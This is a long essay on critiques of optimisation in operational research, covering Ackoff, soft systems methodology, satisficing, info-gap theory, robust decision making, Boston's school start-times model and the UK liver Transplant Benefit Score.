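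Ackoff complained that analysts treated objectivity as an absence of values. In a passage reproduced in ISSS's *Objectivity in Science (Ackoff)*, he called objectivity a property of science as a whole, which science approaches only by taking all possible values into account. One analyst working for one client can't do that. Pidd (2001) makes a similar point in *The futures of OR* by asking whom an improvement is for, since a decision that raises a company's share value may also put many employees out of work. Analysts who believe their method is purely rational can dismiss anyone who objects as irrational.

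Ackoff rejected what he called "predict and prepare", in which analysts forecast the future and then work out how to cope with it. He wanted them instead to help organisations design the future they would like.

### Idealised design

In *Idealized Design*, Ackoff (1993) describes a planning method in which participants imagine that their organisation was destroyed last night while everything around it stayed the same. They then design the organisation they would most like to have now. It may use only existing technology, and it must be able to survive in the present environment, learn and improve. It doesn't have to be affordable or reachable from the organisation's current state. Everyone with a stake in the organisation should take part, including people who know little about how it works. The rest of the planning is about finding ways to close the gap between the design and reality.

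A conversation in Mexico City shows what Ackoff thought optimisers missed. A planner showed him six transport plans and asked how to find the best. Ackoff said comparing them would be a waste of time, because new roads and services would attract more traffic than they could carry, so all six plans would increase congestion. He suggested reducing demand instead, by moving part of the federal government out of the city or by shortening the two-to-three-hour midday break, when many workers travelled home for lunch. The planner said both were impossible in Mexico. Soon afterwards a new president began to do both, though too little of either by Ackoff's account.

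The story is good evidence that the planner had mistaken his own assumptions for constraints. It is weaker evidence about congestion, because nobody built the six plans to compare them or took Ackoff's preferred measures far enough to test them.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Ackoff's critique contains two claims, one much weaker than the other. The weaker claim is that a model's optimum is not guaranteed to be the best decision. This is true, and his 1968 textbook had already stated it. But it does not establish the size of the shortfall, which may be tiny, as with the order quantity, or large, as with many optimised portfolios.

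The strong version of the critique is that optimising is the wrong activity. The formula for the shortfall, f(d) − f(m), requires a definite set of available decisions and a single scale, f, on which to value them. If people only discover their options and aims by working on a mess, neither the set nor the scale exists at the start, so a search for the best option begins too early.

The Mexican plans support part of this claim. Ranking six bad options precisely is of little use, and an optimiser can't choose an option that nobody has put into its model. But once someone had thought of shortening the midday break, planners could have used a traffic model to estimate how much it would help and to compare it with moving a ministry. Most large decisions require both inventing options and choosing among them.

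The same applies to constraints. *On the Squandering of Resources and Profits via Linear Programming* complains that linear programming optimises a given system without accounting for how it came to be that way. Suppose a workshop makes a stool from one board and two hours of labour, and a board and an hour each cost $10. It has paid for 60 boards and 60 hours. The optimum is 30 stools, with 30 boards left over. Had it spent the same $1,200 on 40 boards and 80 hours, it could have made 40 stools. The objection to the first model is sound, but an optimisation model that treats the supplies as variables would produce the better plan.

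Ackoff's attack on forecasting proves less than he thought. He pointed out that drivers carry a spare tyre without forecasting a puncture on their next trip. They only assume that one is possible. This is a good argument against planning for a single predicted future, but carrying a spare can also minimise expected cost. If the chance of a puncture on a trip is one in a thousand and being stranded costs $500, the expected loss without a spare is 50 cents a trip. Carrying one is cheaper if it costs 10 cents a trip.

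Ackoff's argument about interactions is harder to answer. He often said that putting a Rolls-Royce engine in a Hyundai could stop the car from working, and that improving each part of an organisation separately may likewise harm the whole, a danger known as suboptimisation. A larger model can include more of the interactions, but the analyst has to know about them first, and in a mess they keep changing.

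Ackoff (1986), in *Where do You Intend to Go Now?*, limits the strong claim by granting that OR was effective on problems where human choice played little or no part, such as scheduling production, controlling stock, planning routes and replacing equipment. These problems mattered most to managers just after the war, when factories couldn't keep up with demand. By the 1960s the main difficulty was winning customers, and later it was choosing new products and acquisitions, but OR practitioners mostly stayed with the problems they knew. Ackoff compared them to a man who walks around his house with a screwdriver looking for loose screws and, when persuaded to look for other repairs, finds a loose nail and files a slot in its head so he can turn it with the screwdriver.

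### Boundaries, wicked problems and pitfalls

C. West Churchman, a philosopher who had supervised Ackoff's doctorate and written the early textbook with him, concentrated on where analysts draw the boundary of a system. In a 1968 book he proposed asking whether something near the boundary matters to the objectives and whether the decision maker can change it. If it matters but the decision maker can't change it, it belongs to the system's environment, and a model treats it as fixed. A delivery manager may put the number of vans in the environment because head office sets the budget. But if she could persuade head office to buy two more, the boundary was wrong, and working out the best routes for the old fleet may be a poor use of her time.

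The tests depend on whose objectives count. If the drivers' health is not among the manager's objectives, it fails the first test and drops out of the model, however much data about routes is added. Ormerod and Ulrich's *Operational research and ethics* (2013) describes Churchman as the first to systematically question OR's basic assumptions about values.

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of why social problems resist this kind of analysis. They called such problems *wicked*, in contrast to *tame* ones such as a chess puzzle, and listed ten properties of them. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it points to a kind of solution. Someone who blames street crime on too few police will propose hiring more, while someone who blames unemployment will propose creating jobs. Planners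 can't tell when a wicked problem is solved. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently. Every serious attempt has lasting effects, so planners can't experiment freely. Each wicked problem can also be seen as a symptom of another.

Most of these properties are matters of degree. A city can try a bus lane for six months and remove it, but it can't easily remove a motorway. Some formulations of a problem are also better than others, even if none is final. The practical danger, which Churchman raised in a 1967 editorial on Rittel's idea, is that an analyst solves a tame piece of a wicked problem and lets people believe that the whole is under control.

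Majone (1977), in *Pitfalls of Analysis and the Analysis of Pitfalls*, turned such worries into advice for analysts. He used "pitfall" to mean a plausible error that destroys the argument for a conclusion, whereas an ordinary blunder may only change a number. He thought one of the first pitfalls was to overlook problem setting, the step of turning a feeling that something is wrong into a stated problem with goals. This step relies more on imagination and judgement than on technical skill.

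Majone's example of a large policy model is a study of pollution in the Delaware estuary, probably the most thorough of those he considered. It used dissolved oxygen as its only measure of water quality and ignored the surges of sewage that follow heavy rain. He concluded that models can provide evidence on policy questions but not answers, and that people have to weigh this evidence with other evidence and their own judgements, much as a court does.

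Majone also used the theorem of the second best against optimisation, arguing that an ideal model gives no rules for reaching the next best state. This is a strong objection to rules of thumb taken from an ideal model, but a weaker one to the model itself, because an analyst who knows what obstacle prevents the ideal can add it as a constraint and solve again. However, Majone also argued that the analyst can't learn what the obstacle is from the model. He quotes two control theorists who observed that an idealised model of a machine gives no clue to the fault when the real machine doesn't work.

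### Soft systems methodology

Other critics developed methods for working on a mess before or instead of building a quantitative model. Practitioners call these methods *soft OR* or *problem structuring methods*. The best known is soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and his colleagues developed at Lancaster University in the 1970s.

In the classic form of soft systems methodology, the participants first explore the situation, often by drawing a "rich picture" of the people involved and their conflicts. They then write several *root definitions*, each a short description of a system that would make sense from one point of view. For each definition, they work out what activities the system would need and compare these with what really happens. They use the comparison to debate which changes are both desirable in principle and acceptable to the people concerned.

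The CATWOE checklist helps people write a root definition. Pidd used it on the Operational Research Society, of which he was president, and produced five definitions. The table shows two of them.

| | Meaning | A provider of services | Evangelists for OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those who gain or suffer | Members | Organisations in general |
| Actors | Those who do the work | Members, officers and staff | Members, officers and staff |
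| Transformation | What the system does | Gives services in return for subscriptions | Uses the Society's resources to develop and spread OR |
| Weltanschauung (worldview) | The belief that gives it a point | Members want the services | OR has much to offer and could be used more |
| Owners | Those who could close it down | Members | Members |
| Environment | Limits it must accept | Charity law, willingness to pay | Charity law, resources, interested people |

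Each definition implies a different criterion for judging the Society. Pidd reports that it had about 3,000 members and had not grown significantly in 20 years, although demand for OR skills seemed to have risen. That record is disappointing if the Society is a provider of services, judged partly by its membership, but it may be fairly good if the Society is a group of evangelists and had anything to do with the rise in demand. An optimiser needs one of these criteria before starting, whereas people using Checkland's method argue about them as part of the process.

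Soft methods produce results other than an optimum. A soft systems study aims at what Checkland called an accommodation, a set of changes that people with different views can all live with. Colin Eden's method produces a map of what the participants believe causes what. John Friend's strategic choice approach produces a list of decisions to take now, decisions to postpone and uncertainties to investigate in the meantime. Pidd describes the common aim as procedural rationality, Simon's term for good deliberation as opposed to a correct result.

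A good process can still lead to a bad decision. If the participants share a false belief about traffic, they may agree on a plan that makes it worse. Soft methods may reveal an aim or a constraint that a modeller would have missed, but they have no independent way to check whether the agreed plan will work.

### Replies from within OR

Rolfe Tomlinson, who had worked in the OR group of Britain's National Coal Board, took a middle position in a conference address in the summer of 1979, published as Tomlinson (1981), *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis*. He accepted that analysts start from a mess, and had seen that a new team taking over a study halfway through invariably sees the problem differently. But he still called a model "essential but it is not central", because its purpose is to help managers understand their situation. Managers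 often can't answer an analyst's abstract questions properly until the model gives a result they find unacceptable, and the useful conversation begins with the search for the reason. Some managers learn so much from this that their own thinking goes beyond the finished model.

According to Tomlinson's figures from the Coal Board, only 15% of the OR group's tasks over several years involved solving a stated problem, and most of the rest involved helping managers to understand something. This supports Ackoff's view of what managers need. Yet the financial returns were more than twice the group's costs, and Tomlinson says that most of the identifiable savings in industrial OR came from problem solving, so the narrow work that Ackoff thought OR had outgrown was apparently paying for the rest.

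Some optimisers replied that Ackoff had attacked a caricature. *Perspectives on MS Applications* argues that "true optimization" accounts for every relevant factor that anyone can identify. This makes optimisation right by definition but offers no way to identify the factors. Brown and Rosenthal (2008) give more useful, practical advice in *Optimization Tradecraft*. They require every model to come with a plain-language summary that first answers the question "What is the problem?"

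Looking back after two decades, Pidd thought Ackoff had been partly right. He agreed that new strategic messes needed a new approach, and thought Ackoff's proposals had perhaps cleared the way for soft OR. But he thought Ackoff was probably wrong to imply that highly mathematical methods would have little part in strategy, because companies had come to rely on large optimisation models to set prices. Pidd also notes that Ackoff was mainly criticising academic OR in the United States. When the British OR society surveyed practitioners in the 1980s, they reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques. Many were therefore already working in a way Ackoff might have approved of.

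Ackoff treated the closure of corporate OR groups as evidence that the methods had failed, but there are other explanations. Pidd cites research attributing most of the later closures in Britain, where many analysts moved to other departments or to consultancies, to privatisation and competitive pressure. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, Maurice Kirby's review of thirty years of debate, traces the British "crisis of confidence" partly to the end of the long post-war boom, but also records unease about how mathematical academic OR had become. The debate went differently in the United States. Ramage and Shipp report that Ackoff's direct influence on academic OR there is now hard to find.

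There is little evidence that the alternatives work better. Ackoff wrote that in his experience idealised design had *always* helped both the participants and the organisation, but he had no comparison group. His best example is Kodak, where the staff of one computing centre redesigned it, then proposed merging it with two others, and later joined forces with the telecommunications staff. Each step improved the service, by his account, and the company finally outsourced the work at lower cost. During the thirty years he advised the brewer Anheuser-Busch, its share of American beer sales rose from 7% to 41%. A member of the company's founding family thought Ackoff had contributed considerably, but admitted that nobody could trace the exact causes.

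Pidd had only informal reports that academics and practitioners had taken up soft methods, and had heard little about the use of Ackoff's own methods. A 2002 review by Etiënne Rouwette and colleagues covered 107 projects using a related practice, in which clients help to build a simulation model. Most reported benefits such as learning and commitment, but few had a control group. UPS, by contrast, had the savings from its route optimiser checked. Miles driven are easier to check than understanding gained, so the weaker evidence for soft methods partly reflects the kind of work and doesn't prove that they achieve less.

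### School start times in Boston

In 2017 Boston's public schools used optimisation on two closely related problems, with very different results. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first wrote a program to plan the bus routes. The program let the district run 50 fewer buses, a saving the team estimated at $5 million a year. The district then used the team's methods to decide when each school should start.

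Start times affect cost because one bus can serve several schools in turn. If three schools each need 20 buses and a run takes an hour, they need 60 buses when they all start at 8:30, but only 20 when they start an hour apart. Most of Boston's high schools started before 8:00, although medical evidence suggests that teenagers need to sleep later. Starting high schools later without adding buses means that younger children have to start early instead.

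The model chose a time tᵢ for every school i. In simplified form it was

minimise Σ a(i, tᵢ) + Σ b(i, tᵢ, j, tⱼ)

The first sum adds up how unsuitable each school's start time is, for example because teenagers would start too early. The second adds up how the start times of every pair of schools, i and j, together affect the cost of the buses. Someone has to decide how much weight to give an hour of teenagers' sleep against the cost of buses, and the district could change these weights to see other schedules.

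In December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for later high-school starts, after the district had held meetings and surveyed families. The district then published a schedule that changed the hours of about 85% of schools. More than nine in ten high-school students would start after 8:00, up from about a quarter, and the district expected to save millions of dollars. But some elementary schools would open at 7:15 and finish in the early afternoon, when many parents were at work. Parents filled public meetings to protest, thousands signed a petition, and the superintendent withdrew the schedule within weeks.

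In their own 2019 account, the modellers present their method as a way for districts to explore trade-offs and choose the start times that best meet a community's needs. The summary reports the savings from the bus routes and the unanimous vote approving the first reform of start times in 30 years, but leaves out the withdrawal.

Ackoff's distinction between machine-like problems and those that involve people's choices fits this history well. The same team used similar mathematics to plan bus routes and school start times for the same district, but only the routes lasted. A new route changes which bus a child takes, whereas a new start time can also affect a parent's working hours, childcare costs and an older child's job. Each family had arranged its life around the old time.

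The weak claim accounts for much of the failure. A model can take upheaval into account, for instance by adding a penalty for each school that moves, as UPS did for departures from custom. A higher penalty would have produced a schedule that moved fewer schools and saved less.

The strong claim has some merit too, because families disagreed about whose interests should count, and adding a penalty to the model can't resolve that. But a workshop on the ideal school day would have faced the same shortage of buses. Unless the city pays for more, some schools must start early, and a plan for every child to start at 8:30 only postpones the argument about which schools those will be.

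The protest doesn't prove the schedule was worse than the old one. Defenders, including Joi Ito of MIT and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, argued that it would have shared the popular times more fairly between racial groups. The parents who stood to gain the most may not have had the most time to attend meetings. The superintendent withdrew the plan, so the teenagers kept their early starts.

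Families first saw their own school's new time in a finished schedule, after the vote on the principle. The model could have produced dozens of other schedules, including some that moved far fewer schools. The district could have published several with their costs and asked people which ones they could accept.

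## Choosing a satisfactory solution instead of an optimal one

A school district that asks families which schedules they could accept is looking for a schedule that meets a standard, rather than the best one. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon made this idea a general rule for decisions and named it satisficing.

### Search, aspiration and stopping

Most theories of choice give the decision maker a complete list of options. Simon assumed that she has to find them one by one, so she needs a rule for when to stop looking. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise his rule in three steps:

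1. Set an *aspiration level*, the least that would be good enough.
2. Examine options until one meets that level, and take it.
3. If none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and go back to searching.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon cited psychological research in which people's aspirations rose where good options were plentiful and fell where they were scarce.

If options differ in several respects, the decision maker can set an acceptable level for each respect. A family may want a house with three bedrooms, a price under $300,000 and a commute of at most half an hour. It never has to decide how many minutes of commuting a bedroom is worth, so it avoids the search for a common measure that troubled Hitch and McKean. But it will also reject an excellent, cheap house with a commute of 31 minutes.

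Some businesses follow the rule closely. According to Artinger and colleagues, nearly all the dealers in one online used-car market start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. Two almost identical cars at the same dealership can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer.

### Optimisation with search costs

Many economists thought satisficing was nothing new. In 1961 George Stigler analysed the search for a used car as ordinary optimisation, in which the buyer keeps looking until the cost of further search equals its expected benefit. On this view, a satisficer is just an optimiser who counts the cost of searching. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) quotes and disputes the common dismissal of Simon's programme as "just a minor tweak" on optimal search theory.

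In an invented example, a woman selling a house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and each week of waiting costs her $2,000. If she holds out for a price r (in thousands of dollars), the expected gain from one more offer is (300 − r)²/200. This equals the weekly cost of 2 when r is 280, so her best rule is to take the first offer of at least $280,000.

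| Seller's rule | Average wait | Average price minus waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out for $280,000 (the optimum) | 5 weeks | $280,000 |
| Hold out for $298,000 | 50 weeks | $199,000 |
| Hold out for $262,000 | 2.6 weeks | $276,000 |
| Start at $298,000 and drop $5,000 a week | 5.9 weeks | $275,000 |

The same formula gives the second rule if she wrongly believes that offers go up to $320,000, and the third if she believes they stop at $280,000. The last rule uses no formula and starts from the same mistaken price as the second, but it does almost as well as the optimum. The size of the weekly cut matters surprisingly little, since even cuts of $500 would leave her with about $266,000.

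Simon himself had proved that a satisficing rule could be optimal for selling a house. But he argued that to find the optimal rule, the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complex for her to optimise. She could try to improve the estimate, but then she would have to decide how much effort to put into that, and so on without end.

The objection is right that search costs can justify stopping early, but the seller can use them to decide when to stop only if she knows roughly what offers to expect. Simon granted that adjusting aspirations might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimising. The last row of the table shows how a seller could come close to those choices without knowing the distribution of offers.

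### Where the standard comes from

Simon's rule doesn't determine the first aspiration level. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) studies repeated choices between options with unknown rewards. It gives efficient rules for reaching a given aspiration level but calls the choice of that level an open problem.

*Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Burgess, 2025) models search with a time limit. In this model, the best standard is always finite and above the average reward, unless search costs are so high that searching isn't worth starting. Aiming too high also loses more on average than aiming too low. The same is true of the house sale, where overestimating the highest offer by $20,000 costs the seller $81,000 and underestimating it by the same amount costs $4,000.

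Some standards come from outside, such as a legal weight limit or a loan payment. Companies mostly base theirs on their own past results. Artinger and colleagues describe a study which found that magazine publishers began to look at competitors' results when close to bankruptcy. Past results are easy to obtain, but a company that has always done badly may be satisfied with very little.

### The satisficer's curse

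A satisficer usually has to judge options from estimates, which leads to a problem related to the optimizer's curse. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) defines it as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Overestimated options are more likely to pass the threshold, so accepted options are worth less on average than their estimates.

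Suppose the true returns of a company's possible projects are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 3. The company accepts any project with an estimate of at least 10. The accepted projects have an average estimate of 12.1, but their true returns average only 8.5, which is below the company's minimum of 10.

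The remedy is to shrink the estimates, as with the optimizer's curse. Here the best forecast of a project's return is halfway between its estimate and 5, so the company should require an estimate of 15 if it wants an expected return of 10. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, uses similar reasoning to defend managers who seem too cautious. If a firm's present methods are better than a random innovation and its estimates are noisy, it should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than those methods. More successful firms should set a higher threshold.

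### Info-gap theory

Shrinkage requires probabilities, which a decision maker may not have. *Paradox of Choice* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a student choosing a university. She doesn't know what she will care about in two years or whether a famous professor will leave, and any probabilities she assigns to these things are themselves uncertain. Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for such cases. The decision maker works out how wrong the estimates could be before each option failed to meet a requirement, then chooses the option that tolerates the largest error.

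In the simplest version, Ben-Haim gives each option an estimated value and an error scale, which is the value it loses for each unit of error. Its robustness is then

(estimate − requirement) ÷ error scale

or zero if this is negative. Suppose option A has an estimate of 100 and loses 4 per unit of error, while B has an estimate of 90 and loses 1.

| Requirement | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates | Choice |
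|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 85 | 3.75 | 5 | B |
| 90 | 2.5 | 0 | A |
| 95 | 1.25 | Fails without any error | A |

The choice switches at a requirement of about 86.7. An optimiser would always choose A because it has the higher estimate, but someone who requires the full 100 estimated for A has no protection against error. In worst-case optimisation, the analyst instead fixes the size of the error and looks for the option with the best guaranteed value.

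Moshe Sniedovich, an operations research scholar at the University of Melbourne, has been the theory's most persistent critic. Its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little more than a guess. But the calculation starts at that estimate and moves outwards only until the first failure, so it covers only values near an estimate that could be far from the truth. Suppose a third option, C, is worth 85 for every size of error except those between 3 and 4 units, where it is worth 79. If the requirement is 80, C has a robustness of 3, and info-gap theory ranks it below B, which has a robustness of 10. But if the error turns out to be 50 units, C still meets the requirement, while B is worth only 40.

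Ben-Haim has replied, correctly, that his method sets no limit on the error and doesn't assume the estimate is good. But the ranking still depends only on the smallest error that makes each option fail. His lecture notes contain a better defence, the *proxy property*, which holds when the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement. For instance, if the errors of A and B are normal with standard deviations of 16 and 4, A has an 89% chance of reaching 80 and B a 99% chance. The analyst doesn't need to know these percentages to choose B. However, this calculation assumes that the errors are centred on zero and that the two error scales are in the right proportion, so Sniedovich's objection still applies when the estimates are badly biased.

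### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, apply a similar idea to decisions based on a sample of data. The decision maker sets a target cost, τ, somewhat above the lowest cost that the model can achieve on the sample. The method then solves

minimise k subject to E_P[cost of x] − τ ≤ k × Δ(P, P̂) for every P

by choosing the decision x and k ≥ 0. P̂ is the distribution of the sample, P is any distribution that might turn out to be the true one, and Δ is the distance between the two. The number k measures the decision's fragility, since it limits how far the expected cost can exceed the target for each unit of distance. Worst-case methods consider only distributions within a chosen distance of the data, whereas this constraint covers all of them and allows larger misses further away.

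The baker who had seen four busy days out of ten can apply this rule to profit instead of cost. Suppose she can bake any number of loaves from 10 to 20. Based on her data, baking 20 earns the most, $22 a day. She sets a target of $21, which she needs at least 15 loaves to reach. If she bakes 15, her profit falls short of the target by at most $1.50 for every ten percentage points that the share of busy days drops below 40%. If she bakes 20, it falls short by at most $2.75 for every ten points, so she bakes 15. Under the worst-case rule that allowed for any share between 20% and 60%, she would bake 10.

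Long and colleagues tested robust satisficing on simulated portfolios of ten stocks, with a limit of 10% on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. An ordinary optimiser given 30 past returns chose a portfolio whose true average loss in those cases was 25%. At the same average return, robust satisficing often had smaller losses in the worst 5% of cases than worst-case optimisation. With 300 past returns, the two methods did about equally well under the 10% limit, but robust satisficing still did better under tighter limits. Robust satisficing selects an equal split among the stocks whenever that split meets the loss limit and its past average return is at least the target.

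In a second test, a company had to distribute stock among 20 shops after seeing only five past sets of demands. Robust satisficing had lower average costs than worst-case optimisation, and both beat the ordinary optimum. The results of robust satisficing also changed smoothly with the target, while those of worst-case optimisation could jump after a small change in the permitted distance.

These comparisons cover whole ranges of targets and distances, but a manager has to choose a single target or distance in advance. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) mentions a fairer test on well-known data sets, in which the researchers chose both settings by cross-validation and robust satisficing generally did better. In experiments for *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) found that the method's advantage over ordinary optimisation grew as samples became smaller or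 conditions moved away from those in the data. They also prove limits on its errors, but these weaken quickly as the number of uncertain quantities grows.

### Robust decision making

Info-gap theory and robust satisficing both start from a central estimate or a sample. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described an approach for long-term problems where experts can't agree on either. In *robust decision making*, analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for conditions shared by the runs in which it misses its goals. Planners then change the plan to deal with these conditions and test it again. People consider probabilities late, if at all, when discussing whether the conditions that defeat a plan are likely enough to worry about.

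Lempert, David Groves and others at RAND used this approach with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan relied on recycled water and groundwater. They found that the plan was most vulnerable to a combination of a drier climate, lower water imports and less rain soaking into the ground than expected. They then tested versions in which the agency checked its supplies regularly and invested more when they ran low. These did better across the simulated futures than the fixed plan.

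The agency could learn this without agreeing on the probability of a drier climate. But all the futures came from a computer model of the region's water. If that model leaves out earthquakes, no run will include an aqueduct broken by one. The share of runs in which a plan succeeds also depends on which combinations the analysts chose to run, so it isn't the plan's probability of success.

### When simple rules win

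The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that very simple rules, called *heuristics*, can be more accurate than complex methods and take less effort. One such rule, *take-the-best*, compares two options on the most reliable attribute and chooses the better one. If they are equal, it moves to the next attribute. Artinger and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, report a test on 20 data sets, ranging from school dropout rates to property prices. Multiple regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones.

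Marketing managers often assume that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was recent enough. Two researchers tried to show that a sophisticated statistical model predicted better, but the managers' rule did as well or better in three industries. In another study, a rule that counted a new venture's good and bad points classified 83% of ventures correctly, compared with 79% for a linear model.

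The usual explanation divides the average squared error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging predictions over many samples, and variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. A simple rule may have more bias than a complex one, but it has fewer numbers to estimate, so it usually has less variance. Sometimes it has no extra bias. For example, if four yes-or-no attributes have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight exceeds the sum of those after it, so take-the-best always makes the same choice as the full weighted sum.

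This explanation also implies that simple rules should perform worse than optimisation when data are plentiful. Artinger and colleagues cite a study of 63 data sets in which the advantage of heuristics disappeared as the samples grew. They also accept that optimisation is better when all the options, outcomes and probabilities are known. Similarly, optimised portfolios perform better relative to equal shares when there are more data.

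Critics have questioned whether ignoring information is what makes heuristics work. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and simple counting are extreme cases of a Bayesian method that shrinks the weights of a regression. In their simulations, moderate shrinkage beat both the heuristics and ordinary regression, so giving uncertain information less weight worked better than discarding it. A heuristic is still easier to use and explain, and may lose little accuracy.

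A rule's impressive record can also be partly luck. Artinger and colleagues praise the historian Allan Lichtman's rule for American presidential elections, which counts how many of 13 conditions are unfavourable to the party in power. They credit it with predicting every winner from 1984 to 2020, but that is only ten elections, and so many people make forecasts that some could be right every time by chance. In 2024 Lichtman used the rule to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost.

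### What these rules still take from a model

Satisficing doesn't require a complete list of options or a single scale of value, and info-gap theory and robust decision making can also work without probabilities. But all these rules need a way to judge whether an option meets the standard. If that judgement comes from a model, it will miss whatever the model leaves out. Dantzig's diet model, for example, had no limit on salt, so a menu with 200 bouillon cubes a day would have passed any test based on it.

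Satisficing has one advantage when a model is wrong: a satisficer doesn't seek out the options that the model overrates most. In the earlier case, the model is right about 999 plans and overvalues one by $100,000. If that error puts a bad plan first, an optimiser always chooses it. A satisficer goes through the plans in random order and takes the first that meets her standard. If 100 good plans also meet it, she has only a 1 in 101 chance of choosing the bad one. But if she sets the standard so high that only the bad plan meets it, she keeps searching until she finds that plan.

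## Optimisation in automated decision support

Dantzig discovered that his diet model had no limit on salt when he drank what it prescribed. Many organisations now run a model thousands of times and routinely carry out its answers. The nurse or packer who receives an answer usually sees none of the assumptions behind it, and the people who made them rarely see the individual decisions.

Routine use also changes how errors add up. Suppose 1,000 planners make one decision each, and each misjudges a cost by $10, too high or too low at random. Most of the errors cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about $316 (10 × √1,000). If one model makes all 1,000 decisions with the same $10 error each time, the total is wrong by $10,000. But a shared error is easier to fix once someone finds it. For example, the maker of the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need could reduce the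 bias everywhere by changing one label.

### The United Kingdom's liver score

Until 2018 the United Kingdom offered most donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the recipient, mainly by need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, began offering livers from donors who had died of brain death to named patients on a national list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

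For most adults, a patient's place in the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe its two parts. One statistical model predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference over the next five years:

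score = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it

According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation that ranks patients for a liver uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the ranking can change from one liver to the next.

Ranking by benefit is only one possibility. The scheme could have ranked patients by need, giving the liver to whoever would die soonest without it, or by outcome, giving it to whoever would live longest with it. In this invented example, each rule chooses a different patient:

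| Patient | Days without transplant | Days with transplant | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first by need) | 200 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| B (first by outcome) | 900 | 1,650 | 750 |
| C (first by benefit) | 300 | 1,600 | 1,300 |

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation comparing these rules before the scheme began, the benefit rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

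The score isn't used to allocate every liver. The most urgent patients come first, and one liver in ten at the next stage goes to a separate list for patients with unusual conditions, such as unbearable itching, whose need is greater than their risk of death suggests. Centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which make up about a quarter of all transplants. They can also decline a liver offered for a named patient, and one patient received 34 offers.

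### Five years

In April 2025 seven patient groups published a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). It explains that the score stops at five years because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, and argues that this underestimates the benefit to younger people. An invented pair of patients shows how large the effect can be:

| | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Gain within five years | Full gain |
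|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 3 | 25 | 2 | 22 |
| Older patient | 1 | 12 | 4 | 11 |

The older patient has twice the score and half the gain.

Researchers tested the real score with records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, supplemented by synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on three standard measures of severity, but their median score was nearly twice as high.

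| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by only 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant, because most patients in both groups live close to the five-year maximum, but by 598 days in predicted survival without one. So although the score is meant to measure benefit, it ranks these age groups largely by need, with age counting heavily towards need. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to reach the most urgent level first.

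The predictions of survival without a transplant may also be biased. Doctors tend to transplant the sickest patients first, so the records don't show how long those patients would have lived on the waiting list.

Ranking older patients higher has a reasonable defence. A patient who can survive for three years is more likely to live long enough to receive a later liver than one who will die within the year. After the scheme began, a larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages. A longer horizon would favour younger patients, and data alone can't determine whether that would be fairer.

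The defence is weaker for patients who wait for years in poor health. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, told the patient groups about being too ill to work by the second year. The score counts a day in that condition the same as a day in good health.

### The scheme's record

Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that in the first two years of the National Liver Offering Scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after joining the list improved, while survival after a transplant did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic closed several centres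 for part of that period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scheme's score.

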